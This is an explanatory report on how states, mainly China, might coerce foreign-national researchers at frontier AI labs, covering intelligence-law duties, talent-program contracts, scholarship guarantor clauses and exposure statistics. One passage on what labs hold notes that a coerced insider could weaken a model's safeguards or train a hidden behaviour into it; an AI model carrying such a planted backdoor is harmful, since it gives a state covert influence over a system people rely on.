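# State Coercion of Foreign-National AI Researchers: Law, Family Pressure, Evidence and Protection

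## What is state coercion of a researcher abroad, and who is exposed to it?

State coercion of a researcher abroad occurs when a government threatens someone working in another country, or their relatives or property, to make that person act on its behalf. In artificial intelligence, the main concern is the frontier AI labs, the few companies that train the most capable models, because they hire heavily from abroad and hold things that governments want. The government is normally the researcher's home state, meaning the country where they are or were a citizen, or where close relatives live. China is the most documented and most debated case. Saudi Arabia, Iran and Russia have also threatened people outside their borders, a practice known as transnational repression.

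In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI lab in San Francisco gets a video call from her father. He says that a very polite police officer is sitting with him and would like to hear what she is working on. Her brother's business licence comes up for renewal next month. That day, the officer asks only that she promise to take his next call.

Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening harm to them, their relatives or their property. The officer has done this without making an explicit threat. A coerced insider is an employee with legitimate access who misuses it because a state threatens them. The engineer has not misused her access, so she is not yet a coerced insider. She will not become one if she refuses or reports the approach to her employer.

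### Recruitment, theft and loyalty

The case would not be coercion if certain details were different. If the caller were a university dean who offered the engineer a laboratory, a housing allowance and a good salary in return for her team's methods, it would be paid recruitment, and she could refuse and lose only the offer. If nobody called and she copied files to found a company, it would be theft for personal gain, even if the company were in her home country and a ministry there welcomed it. The US case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, centred on AI trade secrets and a start-up in China, not on a threat to him.

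Ordinary loyalty to a home country is also distinct from coercion. An engineer may want her country to do well, be glad when its AI models improve, and one day move back, all without breaking a law. Yang Zhilin, for example, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and returned to China to found Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019 and found that ten, including Yang, had since left for Chinese companies or universities. Such moves can be explained without any threat.

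Coercion and willing theft also need different remedies. An audit of outside income may expose a paid recruit but will not detect a coerced one. A coerced employee who trusts her employer might come forward, which a willing thief has no reason to do.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, similarly distinguished coercion from incentives at the committee's June 2026 hearing, *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States*. He said the party pressures members of the diaspora through their family ties in China, business dependencies and immigration worries, sometimes to get them to pass along information. The hearing dealt mostly with state and local politics, and he described a pattern without counting cases.

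In practice it can be hard to tell a threat from a withheld favour. An officer who hints that the brother will lose a licence he would otherwise keep is making a threat, while one who hints at a contract the brother would never otherwise win is offering a bribe to a relative. Many cases fall in between, because officials grant permits and promotions at their own discretion and the family cannot know what would have happened anyway. A workable test is whether refusing leaves the family worse off than they could have expected to be if the officer had never contacted the engineer. If it does, the pressure is coercion. An officer can also do both at once, offering money while hinting that the licence is at risk.

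A home state can pressure a researcher abroad in four main ways. It can invoke a law that obliges citizens to help its security services. It can hold her to a contract, such as a scholarship that requires her to return. It can pressure her through relatives, as the officer did, which is called coercion by proxy. Or it can wait until she travels home and then question her, detain her or impose an exit ban, which is an order not to leave the country. These methods are easy to combine. The officer in the living room may cite a legal duty, and the engineer may already have a ticket home for the holidays.

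### The steps of an attempt

For the officer to obtain a secret through that call, the state has to identify the right person, reach her, control something she values, make a demand, get her to carry it out and keep the operation hidden.

A state can easily identify researchers abroad from public information. *Voices of Innovation*, a study of leading US-based AI researchers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traced the backgrounds of 217 people through LinkedIn profiles, CVs, Google Scholar pages and Wikipedia. In a 2026 analysis, The Economist examined 483 people credited with work on OpenAI's GPT-5 and counted those with Chinese degrees. A security service with access to school and household records can presumably identify people more thoroughly, but it cannot easily see from outside which of them can open which files.

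If the engineer's parents still live in the country, the officer can reach her with a phone call. People differ most in whether the state holds something they value. The officer has little leverage over a colleague whose whole family has emigrated, who owns nothing at home and never visits.

Demanding a particular file is riskier for the state than asking what someone is working on, which reveals very little. The specific demand shows what the officer's service wants and gives the engineer something concrete to report.

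She then has to deliver what the officer wants, but she may lack access or be caught by the lab's monitoring. She may also stall, or send stale documents that he cannot easily check. Secrecy depends on her as much as on him. Fear for her father is a strong reason to keep quiet, but unlike a well-paid recruit, she also has a grievance against the people who frightened him. Moolenaar told the committee that the party often deliberately obscures such tactics so that local authorities struggle to detect them. If he is right, a shortage of reported cases is less reassuring than it would be for a crime such as burglary.

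If each of the six steps had a 70 percent chance of working (an invented figure), independently of the others, one attempt would succeed about 12 percent of the time (0.7 to the sixth power). Twenty attempts on twenty people would have about a 92 percent chance of producing at least one success, so the size of the exposed group matters as well as the odds against any one person. The real steps are not independent, because a service that can send an officer to the father's home can reach the engineer and find its leverage in a single visit. Each failure also leaves behind someone who may talk to the FBI, which ought to make a state more selective than this calculation suggests.

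### What a lab holds that a state would want

Model weights get most of the attention. They are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it.

Training methods are harder to secure because much of the knowledge is in people's heads, including which mixture of data worked and which training runs failed and why. An engineer can pass this on in conversation without triggering an alarm on file transfers. The same is true of plans, such as what the lab will train next, on how many chips, and when it intends to release the result. A state could also use an insider with the right access to weaken a model's safeguards or train a hidden behaviour into it, which would give the state influence over a system that other people rely on.

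Most staff cannot do the most damaging of these things. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a 2026 article about export controls, sorts lab employees by the harm their access could cause. The top group is the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. The middle group is people who query unreleased models or test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The article argues that everyone else needs only basic screening. The middle group's access is more sensitive than it sounds because an internal model is typically more capable and less constrained than the public version, and a test of its weapons knowledge can show controlled information to whoever runs it.

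That ranking is by harm. A coercing state would also care how easy each item is to obtain, and ranking by ease would nearly reverse the order, since a great many employees could describe a method or a plan over the phone.

### How many people this concerns

The most widely circulated figure is that 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers are foreign-born or foreign-educated. This CSET figure covers the 217 people who made at least one of three top-100 lists (most papers, most citations, highest h-index, a measure that combines the two) for AI papers published from 2010 to 2021 with a US affiliation. Fifty of them (about 23 percent) came from China, 14 from India, 10 from the United Kingdom and nine from Taiwan. Roughly three quarters of the 217 held university posts while publishing, and by September 2022 most were late in their careers or retired, so the figure is a poor guide to the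 much younger staff of a frontier lab.

A second series classifies researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, by the country of their first degree. The think tank MacroPolo began it with the 2019 conference and repeated it for 2022 in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.* gives the 2022 breakdown for US institutions. The Economist applied the method to 600 papers, with almost 4,000 authors, from the 2025 conference.

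| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At US institutions, with a first degree from China | 27% | 38% | about 35% |
| At US institutions, with a first degree from the US | 31% | 37% | about 35% |
| All authors worldwide, with a first degree from China | 29% | 47% | about 50% |

The newest count, Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), found that the China-educated share of researchers working in the United States had risen by 4 percentage points since 2022, whereas The Economist's figure implies a fall of 3. The Carnegie study, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, used a larger sample of more than 10,000 authors from the same 2025 conference. But it depends on authors who keep structured public profiles of their education and jobs, as Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* notes, and handling missing profiles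 differently could shift the result by a few points. Either way, at least a third of these elite researchers took a first degree in China, and about as many took one in the United States.

Most China-educated authors are not exposed to this kind of coercion because they work in China. The share working there was 69 percent in 2025, up from 57 percent in 2022. Hindustan Times reports that Ma and Yang's sample includes 5,903 China-educated authors, so roughly 1,800 work elsewhere.

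Conference authors are not all lab employees, either. Of the 87 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang found still at US institutions, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. The labs publish no breakdown of their staff by origin, and the partial evidence varies too widely to support a single percentage for all of them. The Economist found that 15 percent of the 483 GPT-5 contributors in its analysis had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, but that group included marketing, design and leadership staff. A leaked list of the researchers at Meta's superintelligence lab, formed in June 2025, described half of them as being from China.

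### Educated in China, citizen of China, relatives in China

The Chinese figures above, except CSET's and the Meta list, are based on degrees. A degree shows where someone studied, but a state needs other information to coerce them. Brookings, in *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership*, gives the example of a member of the core technical team for Sora, OpenAI's video generator, who grew up in China, finished high school in Nanjing and took a first degree at Berkeley. The talent trackers count that person as American, and would count a Malaysian graduate of Peking University as Chinese.

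The trackers do not record citizenship. CSET says it had no information on citizenship, residency or visas, and its "foreign-educated" label covers anyone who pursued a degree abroad, which read literally includes an American with an Oxford doctorate. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that people without US citizenship made up nearly half of the AI-relevant PhD graduates of US universities, but that figure covers every nationality, and students rather than employees.

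Exposure to coercion by proxy depends on where a researcher's relatives live, which none of these sources records. For example, a Tsinghua graduate who became a US citizen years ago and whose parents now live in California would appear in every count of China-educated talent, but an officer in Beijing would have very little leverage over her. Her colleague, born in Ohio and educated at MIT, would appear in none of the counts, even if his wife's parents lived in Chengdu, where officials could visit them at any time.

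Each means of pressure reaches a different set of people. Some laws apply only to citizens, and a contract binds only those who signed it. Pressure through family requires relatives within the state's reach, and an exit ban works only on someone who travels to the country imposing it. Some researchers counted at American institutions may not be abroad. In an early study, MacroPolo (2019) assigned employers to the country of their headquarters, so a Chinese-born researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing counted as working for an American institution.

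Public debate often confuses these groups. At the June 2026 hearing Ro Khanna, the House Select Committee's ranking member, said that 38 percent of top AI researchers in the United States are of Chinese origin, then cited Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head. The 38 percent matches the 2022 count of people with first degrees from Chinese universities. Huang was born in Taiwan and took his degrees in the United States. Khanna was right to warn against treating Chinese Americans as suspects, but he used a statistic about schooling as if it described ancestry.

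Even the schooling figures are thin for the other home states. Ma and Yang give no numbers for Iran, Russia or Saudi Arabia in their key findings, and CSET does not list any of the three among the most common origins. An Iranian researcher with parents in Tehran is still exposed to the same kind of call as the engineer in San Francisco, however few of her compatriots work at the lab.

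## Can Chinese law compel a citizen working abroad to hand over secrets?

Chinese law very probably requires a Chinese citizen working in San Francisco to help China's intelligence services, but the Chinese state has no lawful way to enforce that duty there. It can act only against her relatives and property in China, and against her if she visits. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty covers an AI lab's secrets, and no known court ruling settles the question.

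If the officer in her father's living room told the engineer that every citizen must support the country's intelligence work, he would be paraphrasing Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* (2017). The law took effect on 28 June 2017. It was last amended on 27 April 2018, according to China Justice Observer (2020), a legal information site.

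### What the National Intelligence Law requires

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law obliges organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret whatever they learn about that work. The state promises to protect those who help.

Article 14 lets intelligence agencies invoke this general duty. When lawfully doing intelligence work, they may ask the organisations and citizens concerned for any necessary help. Translations of the Chinese verb for "ask", *yaoqiu*, differ in force. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by its intelligence service, uses "request". China Justice Observer uses "require", and the China analyst Murray Scot Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, uses "demand". The verb can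 carry any of these meanings.

Article 10 authorises the agencies to use the necessary means and channels to work at home and abroad. Politicians often cite it as proof that the duty applies to citizens overseas, but it describes where officers may operate and does not mention citizens.

Under Article 16, officers with the right approval and identification may enter restricted places, question people and examine files. Tanner points out that this article, unlike Articles 7 and 14, covers "individuals" of any nationality, so a foreign engineer visiting Beijing could also be questioned.

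Article 28 penalizes anyone who obstructs intelligence work. The intelligence agency may recommend that the person's employer dismiss or discipline them. State security or the police may issue a warning or detain them for up to fifteen days, and prosecutors can take over if the conduct amounts to a crime. No article sets a penalty for simply declining to help.

Article 29 sets much the same penalties for anyone who leaks secrets about intelligence work. If the engineer refuses the officer and then tells her lab's security team about the call, she may face no penalty under the written law for refusing, but reporting the call exposes her to punishment. An employer who asks staff to report approaches is asking some of them to take that risk.

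Article 5 also limits who can invoke the law to state security organs, the intelligence units of the police, and military intelligence. An ordinary neighbourhood policeman is not included, though the engineer's father could hardly tell him from an intelligence officer, and asking would take courage.

### The Counterespionage Law

A second statute, the National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which revised a 2014 law, covers a narrower subject but imposes firmer duties. Article 8 requires citizens to assist counterespionage work, and Article 16 requires them to report espionage they discover. Under Article 26, they must cooperate when officers collect documents and data. Under Article 32, people whom officers question about espionage must answer truthfully and "may not refuse".

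All this depends on an inquiry into espionage against China. Article 4 defines espionage broadly, covering data "related to national security or interests" as well as state secrets, but an American lab's training methods are not evidence of spying on China. The officer could more plausibly ask, as part of such an inquiry, which of the engineer's colleagues used to work for US intelligence or whether the lab has defence contracts. The answers would also be useful to him for other purposes. Article 11 forbids using such information for anything except counterespionage, but the engineer has no way to check how it is used.

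Article 31 of the Counterespionage Law requires at least two officers for formal questioning, with identification and a signed record. A lone officer chatting over tea meets none of these requirements, so the visit to her father is probably not an exercise of powers under that law, even if the officer cites it.

### How far the duty goes

Many Western politicians and analysts read Article 7 as binding every Chinese citizen everywhere. Rick Perkins, then a Canadian member of Parliament, told a witness that the law compels all Chinese nationals "at home and abroad" to collaborate with state agents on request (openparliament.ca). Cappelin (2026) writes in *Can Sweden's new public procurement legislation mitigate "China risk"?* that it obliges all Chinese citizens and companies to supply information when asked. Samantha Hoffman and Elsa Kania wrote in 2018 that the obligation applies regardless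 of borders (*Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws*, The Strategist). The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) was more careful, warning companies in a bulletin that Chinese laws may compel "locally-employed" Chinese nationals of US firms to assist intelligence efforts. "Locally-employed" here describes staff in China.

Gu Bin, of Beijing Foreign Studies University, disagreed in the Financial Times, arguing that Article 7 does not authorise pre-emptive spying and that intelligence work must be defensive. Bonnie Girard, in *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019), replied that the law's power is "insidious and pervasive" and suggested that Gu's article was part of an official effort to defend it. The better objection is that a purely defensive mandate is hard to reconcile with Article 10, which has the intelligence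 agencies work abroad using whatever means are necessary.

In *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (2024), Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation site China Law Translate, doubts that the drafters meant Article 7 to make citizens gather or share information. The article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, since the law's penalties are for obstruction. Intelligence work must also be "in accordance with law", which might include China's statute on personal data. The law never defines "intelligence", but Daum finds the strongest clue to its meaning in Article 11, which tells the agencies to collect information about conduct that endangers China and that foreigners carry out, direct or collude in. On that reading, an unreleased training method is not intelligence, and an intelligence officer has no legal claim to it.

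Tanner's article gives the strongest reply, because it starts from Article 2 instead of Article 11. Article 2 ties intelligence work to the leadership's "comprehensive" idea of national security, which includes economic and social development and so covers almost anything, including AI. Article 2 seems the better guide because it states the purpose of all intelligence work, while Article 11 describes one task. But a court could favor either article, and no Chinese court has publicly ruled on the question.

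Daum's point about penalties is weaker than it looks because, as Tanner notes, the National Intelligence Law does not define obstruction or distinguish it from a failure to assist. Hoffman and Kania quote the implementing rules for the Counterespionage Law, the State Council's *中华人民共和国反间谍法实施细则* (2017), under which a person who has a legal duty to assist and refuses shows an intention to obstruct. These rules were written for a different statute, which has since been revised. CISTEC's *中国の改正「反スパイ法」に関する補足* (2023), a note from a Japanese trade-security body, warned that rules for the revised law might take time to appear, so the status of the old ones is uncertain. Still, an official could use them as a model for treating refusal as obstruction under the National Intelligence Law.

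The phrase "in accordance with law" would protect the engineer only if someone independent could rule a demand unlawful. Article 27 lets people report abuses by intelligence officers and forbids retaliation against those who do. But Tanner found no procedure for suspending an improper demand while a complaint is heard, and no clause that allows anyone to refuse such a demand.

The draft National Intelligence Law that officials published for comment in May 2017 listed state organs, armed forces, parties, social organisations, enterprises, public institutions and citizens. The final text shortened the list to "organisations" and "citizens". Tanner sees the change as a concession to critics. *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, treats it as a deliberate catch-all that widened the duty. The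 drafting history cannot settle which reading is right, but the answer hardly matters for the engineer, because both versions include "citizens".

Tanner's position lies between the two camps. Tanner describes the law as shifting citizens' obligations from defence, such as guarding secrets and reporting spies, towards offence, meaning active help with collecting intelligence. But Tanner treats the law's reach as unsettled, because so much depends on implementing regulations that officials might never publish. This is a more useful description than either "everyone must spy" or "nobody has to", because the drafters left the duty vague and the agencies get to interpret it first.

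### Making a rule for citizens abroad and enforcing it there

Under international law, a state may make rules for its nationals wherever they live, but it may not send officials into another country to enforce them without that country's consent. Most of the confusion over the National Intelligence Law comes from failing to distinguish making rules from enforcing them abroad.

Mannheimer Swartling's report is the usual authority on whether China's National Intelligence Law applies abroad. The firm notes that the Cybersecurity Law is expressly limited to Chinese territory, while the National Intelligence Law has no such limit. Because Chinese citizens remain citizens when they leave the country, the firm concludes that the National Intelligence Law "could be construed" to cover those living elsewhere. Non-citizens abroad would fall outside it.

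The firm says it worked from an English translation, read the words literally, applied principles of international law, and did not interpret the statute as a Chinese court would. It examined which companies the law covers, not what the duty requires. The report therefore supports the claim that the engineer has some duty under Chinese law, but not that the duty includes handing over her employer's files. It adds that cooperation could break the law of the country where she works.

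Huawei, which was trying to stay in Western 5G networks, commissioned a legal opinion from the Chinese firm Zhong Lun that reached a different answer. Yuan Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, tested the firm's claims on other lawyers. Zhong Lun argued that Huawei's employees outside China are not subject to the law's "territorial jurisdiction". That is true of enforcement, but it is doubtful that employees abroad owe no duty under the law. Zhang Yesui, then a vice-minister of foreign affairs, told reporters that China asks its companies abroad to obey local laws, but that policy assurance does not bind an intelligence officer. Paul Haswell, a partner at Pinsent Masons in Hong Kong, called the question of territory "a red herring", because a person who refuses the state will face consequences whatever the statute provides.

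Other states also enforce rules on citizens abroad through the property they have at home. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the US Supreme Court upheld fines on an American oil executive who was living in France and had ignored a subpoena, and it let the government collect from his property in the United States. So pressure through assets at home can be an ordinary legal measure. But Blackmer had notice, a hearing and an appeal, and only he was fined. The engineer would get none of these protections, and her brother might suffer for her refusal.

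The written penalties for refusing are a weak threat. An engineer who refuses faces fifteen days' detention, which nobody can impose in California, while stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government carries up to fifteen years in a US prison. If the statute were all that was at stake, an engineer who cared only about her own liberty would refuse without much thought.

The state's power to stop citizens from leaving the country has more force than the duty to help. Article 33 of the Counterespionage Law lets the state security ministry bar a Chinese citizen from leaving if the citizen might harm national security or cause significant losses to national interests once abroad. The ministry can act on this prediction alone, without a criminal charge or proof of past conduct. China's 2026 regulation on exit and entry is also relevant to anyone planning a trip home.

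Naturalisation should take a person outside the duty, because Chinese law does not recognise dual nationality, but in practice it may not. In *Kinas underrättelselag* (2025), Hanna Carlsson, an analyst at Sweden's national China centre, gives the example of Gui Minhai, a publisher and Swedish citizen. Chinese authorities maintain that Gui has taken Chinese citizenship back.

### Compulsory assistance in other countries

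Defenders of the Chinese law can fairly reply that democracies also make people help their security services in secret. Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 lets agencies order communications companies, including software makers, to help them reach data. No judge has to approve the order first, and an employee who reveals it can face up to five years in prison. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers require a company to maintain the ability to hand over communications, and the company may not disclose the order without permission. The US government has secretly directed providers to assist with surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

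These laws apply mainly to companies that carry or store communications. The 2018 act does not require an Australian who works for a Chinese AI company to give the Australian government that company's secrets. Article 7, by contrast, covers every Chinese citizen and organisation, whatever their work.

Companies' legal recourse also differs between countries. In Britain, a judicial commissioner must approve the minister's notice, and when Apple challenged one in 2025, the tribunal that hears such cases refused to keep even the existence of the dispute secret. The Australian act gives a company a defence if complying in another country would break that country's law, which is the same conflict the engineer would face. Tanner notes that US companies and foundations have brought many suits against National Security Letters, which are FBI demands for records that usually come with a gag order.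 One lawyer at a Chinese firm told Yang that China "does not have such a litigation path" for companies. Zhong Lun answered that such cases are rare, so it is normal for there to be no published precedent.

Yahoo's history shows both the value and the limits of being able to challenge a government order in court. In the United States in 2008, the company fought a secret surveillance order before two courts, lost, and complied. In China, it gave the authorities information about the emails of the journalist Shi Tao, and in 2005 a court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison. Yang found no public example of a company refusing such a request from Beijing, short of leaving the country. American judges often side with the government too, and when Microsoft won a case about emails stored in Dublin, Congress responded with a law requiring companies to produce data held overseas. But in the United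 States, Yahoo's lawyers could at least contest the order without putting anyone's family at risk.

### From the law to the individual

*How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that the law requires cooperation from "all Chinese everywhere". It concludes that, because outsiders cannot know whom Beijing has called on, the only prudent course is to treat every Chinese citizen as a potential intelligence collector.

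The conclusion does not follow from this uncertainty. The duty applies equally to a billion people, so it cannot help a lab decide which engineers need protection or closer attention. The law helps mainly with one of the six steps in a coercion attempt, making the demand, and provides neither leverage nor access.

Timing also counts against the inference. If the statute made people dangerous, the danger should have risen sharply in June 2017. Canada's intelligence service published the judgment that the law "makes explicit what has long been done in practice", and Carlsson agrees that it changed little for Chinese citizens. Even Cappelin, who reads the law broadly, found that the risks people cite in Swedish public procurement are often potential rather than backed by evidence. Tanner thought the law seemed designed to create mistrust between foreigners and their Chinese colleagues. If so,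 an employer who suspects everyone helps Beijing achieve that aim.

A vague law with light penalties does not mean the risk is low, either. Even Daum, who reads Article 7 more narrowly than almost anyone, accepts that a direct request from security officials would be hard to resist. Carlsson attributes this to power and custom rather than to any statute, and adds that relatives or property in China can matter more than a passport.

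## What do foreign talent programs and state scholarships oblige researchers to do?

A contract can give a state a specific promise from a researcher and a sum owed if the researcher breaks it, neither of which China's intelligence law provides. Talent programs pay researchers abroad and typically require them to commit part of their year, hand over the results of their work and accept limits on when they can leave. State scholarships require students to return home, and some make relatives or friends liable if they do not.

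### Who recruits, and what they pay

China's best-known talent program was the Thousand Talents Plan, which the central government started in 2008 to attract senior scientists. A branch for people under 40, the Thousand Youth Talents Plan, gave Chinese returnees the same benefits as foreign recruits, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Chip war*. Although the government sets up these programs, recruits usually sign their contracts with a university or research institute. In one typical sequence, a researcher signs a provisional contract with a university, which recommends her to the program, and she starts the job once the program accepts her.

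Talent program contracts could pay large sums. *Safeguarding Academia*, a 2025 bulletin from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, gives the terms of two Thousand Talents contracts. James Lewis, a physicist at West Virginia University, was to receive a salary of 600,000 yuan (about $86,000), a living subsidy of 1 million yuan and 4 million yuan for research. In return he had to work in China for at least nine months a year for three years. Charles Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, was to receive up to $50,000 a month, up to $150,000 for living expenses and about $1.5 million for joint research at a university in Wuhan.

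Joining a talent program is not in itself illegal in the United States, and Lewis and Lieber were convicted for deceit. Lewis pleaded guilty to fraud after claiming leave to care for a newborn and spending most of the semester working in China. A jury convicted Lieber of lying to federal authorities about his affiliation and of failing to report income.

China stopped promoting Thousand Talents while US authorities were investigating scientists, then revived the effort under other names. The main replacement is Qiming, which China's industry ministry oversees, according to a Reuters report carried by the Taipei Times (2023). Reuters drew on three people with knowledge of the matter and more than 500 government documents. Signing bonuses were typically 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), with help buying a home. One of the three people said most successful applicants had studied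 at top US universities and held at least one doctorate, a claim also reported in South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. Thousands had applied, but Reuters could not establish how many Qiming had recruited.

Provinces and cities run their own programs. Strider's *The PRC's 15th Five-Year Plan* describes a proposed "New Thousand Talents Program" through which Beijing's municipal government would seek 1,000 top scientists, mainly from the United States and Europe, in fields including AI. Strider sells intelligence about such risks and benefits if they seem large, and a proposal does not show what a signed contract would require of researchers.

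A senior engineer at a frontier lab may earn more in a year than the largest Qiming bonus, so a laboratory of her own would probably attract her more than money. It also matters whether she would move or commute, because someone who goes back and forth can take new knowledge on every trip, while someone who moves home takes what she knows once. The National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024), citing research by Zweig and Kang, found that part-time programs caused the US government far more trouble than full-time ones.

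### What the contracts require

In 2019 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published extracts from Thousand Talents contracts. It objected particularly to clauses that required secrecy or the Chinese side's permission to leave, which it thought gave the Chinese government significant leverage over members.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, has posted eight contracts as examples of the kind it prohibits. It blacked out the names and replaced the country's name with "CoC", for country of concern, so readers cannot be sure which state is behind each contract. NSF's *MFTRP Example Contract 3*, *MFTRP Example Contract 4* and *MFTRP Example Contract 6* show how much the terms vary. Contract 6 renews the appointment of a US citizen.

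| | Contract 3 (2013) | Contract 4 (2016) | Contract 6 (undated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time owed | At least nine months a year for three years | At least 60 days a year for five years | Up to two months a year for five years |
| Results | Belong to the university as works for hire | Belong to the university, unless the parties agree to share them | No ownership clause; the host comes first on papers from work done there |
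| Leaving | Three months' notice, consent from the university and a second body, liability for breach | Six months' notice, the university's consent, return of unspent research money | Consent of both sides |

The ownership clauses would be normal in a full-time job. They become a problem when the recruit has a second employer with a similar clause, because both institutions may then own the same idea.

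Contract 4 also forbids both parties from disclosing its contents to any third party. If a recruit has a job in the United States and is required to report outside work there, she would have to break either that requirement or the contract's secrecy clause.

Some contracts also oblige researchers to recruit others. Contract 4 calls for the researcher to take in two to six students and invite two to five well-known scholars to lecture. Contract 6 calls for the scientist to host young researchers as visiting scholars in their American group and to help bring other scientists into named programs. Hosting visitors is normal in academia, but at an AI lab it could give an outsider access to colleagues and unpublished work.

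The clauses on leaving look harsher in isolation than in context. Contract 4 bars the researcher from resigning without consent, but it also bars the university from dismissing a researcher who performs well unless the researcher agrees. These mutual limits suggest ordinary personnel drafting more than an attempt to trap foreigners. NSF's *MFTRP Example Contract 7* also lets a recruit leave only by agreement, after three months' notice, and bans substantial part-time work at other institutions in the country.

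The contracts contain little detail on governing law. Contracts 3 and 4 require the recruit to obey the host state's laws, but they leave disputes to negotiation and name no court or arbitrator. *Personal agreement best practices* (2020), a checklist from Washington University in St. Louis, warns staff about contracts that do not specify which translation prevails. It also warns that spoken assurances will not help, because anyone who examines the arrangement later will rely on the written text.

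The legible text of these four contracts contains no request for another employer's secrets. Contract 6 even requires the scientist to avoid conflicts of interest with research at the home institution and to work outside normal hours or as that institution's policies allow. These are old university contracts, and a Qiming contract with a company might be quite different.

### State scholarships and the people who guarantee them

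The evidence that researchers' families are exposed is stronger for scholarships than for talent programs. The China Scholarship Council, an agency under the education ministry, pays for Chinese students to study abroad. CSET's *China Scholarship Council Subsidized Study Abroad Agreement* (2020) is a translation of a version printed in 2018. CSET found it on a student's blog and chose it because it was the most detailed of several in circulation. Later versions may differ.

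Under the 2018 agreement, the student must return to China on time and serve there for at least two years. During that period she may not spend more than three months abroad, apart from work trips that her employer approves. While studying, she must register with the Chinese embassy or consulate within ten days of arriving, report regularly on her progress and "obey the guidance and management" of the embassy. These duties continue even if she gives up the funding to take another scholarship.

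Failing to return, delaying return by more than three months without permission, or changing visa type or nationality without approval is a serious breach. The council may then demand repayment of up to everything it spent, plus damages of up to 30 percent. At a hypothetical rate of $2,000 a month, a student funded for a four-year doctorate would owe up to $96,000 in compensation and $28,800 in damages. The total of $124,800 is about 870,000 yuan at the exchange rate in CSET's note.

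If she does not pay, two guarantors must. Each must be a Chinese citizen with a steady job and personal assets, and no older than 60 when the guarantee ends. For a four-year doctorate followed by two years of service, they can be no older than 54 at signing, a limit that many parents of a student in her twenties meet. But a married couple may not both be guarantors, so she needs at least one person besides her mother and father, such as an aunt or a former teacher. A guarantor who goes abroad for more than three months during her studies must be formally replaced. The full debt is more than seven years' pay for someone earning 120,000 yuan a year.

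Besides guaranteeing the money, the guarantors promise to "urge" the student to return and to help the council hold her to account if she does not. So even before any police visit, the agreement makes people she cares about responsible for bringing her back. Chinese courts hear all disputes under Chinese law. It is unclear how often the council collects from guarantors, and how frightening the clause should be depends heavily on that.

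Other countries besides China impose return duties. Kazakhstan's Bolashak scholarship, which dates from 1993, requires graduates to come back and work for several years, and families have pledged real estate as security. Saudi Arabia has used a different kind of control over sponsored students. In August 2018, after Canada criticised the arrest of Saudi activists, it told thousands of its scholarship students, who had no part in the dispute, to leave Canadian universities.

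The United States also requires some foreign researchers to return home. A researcher who comes on a J-1 exchange visa with her home government's money must generally spend two years at home before she can get an H-1B work visa or permanent residence. One common way to get a waiver starts with a letter of no objection from her embassy. A Chinese scholar under this rule who wants a job at an American lab may therefore have to ask the Chinese government for such a letter.

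### European universities and the scholarship council

Several European universities stopped taking council-funded students in 2023, for different reasons. In Sweden, the terms of the agreement caused alarm (The PIE News, 2023). Lund and Uppsala stopped accepting the council's students, and the Karolinska Institute cancelled a joint program.

Aarhus University's staff notice *CSC on hold* said the Danish university had paused taking scholars and guests from the China Scholarship Council because it was concerned about the working conditions of people who had signed such contracts. It stressed that other Chinese applicants could still come.

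The University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany stopped accepting Chinese state-funded students and researchers over espionage concerns. Peng reported in *Germany's University of Erlangen-Nuremberg stops accepting state-funded Chinese students and researchers* that the German government backed the decision and that some academics feared wider restrictions. The PIE News' *German university suspends China-funded scholars* (2023) described the suspension as temporary and said current scholarship holders could stay. Dutch News' *Universities raise alarm about Chinese scholarship programme* (2023) reported that Dutch universities were also becoming reluctant to accept these scholars, and that the Netherlands already had about 2,000 postgraduates funded by the China Scholarship Council.

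These decisions mean a university no longer hosts people under the agreement, but they do little for anyone who has already signed it. They are also a weak defence against espionage, because an officer can visit a self-funded student's parents just as easily, even though she has no guarantors. The Swedish National China Centre's *Swedish research collaborations with China still increasing but politically more difficult* (2025) found that some Swedish researchers regretted losing the council's students.

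### The US definition of a malign program

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 defines a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" by two tests, and an arrangement must meet both. The U.S. Code sets out the first as a list of nine conditions. A foreign government, or an entity linked to one, must offer pay, research money, travel, a title or some other reward in exchange for at least one of them. They include:

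- transferring a US organisation's non-public information without authorisation
- having to recruit others into the program
- being unable to end the contract except in extraordinary circumstances
- having to hide the arrangement from an employer or a US funding agency

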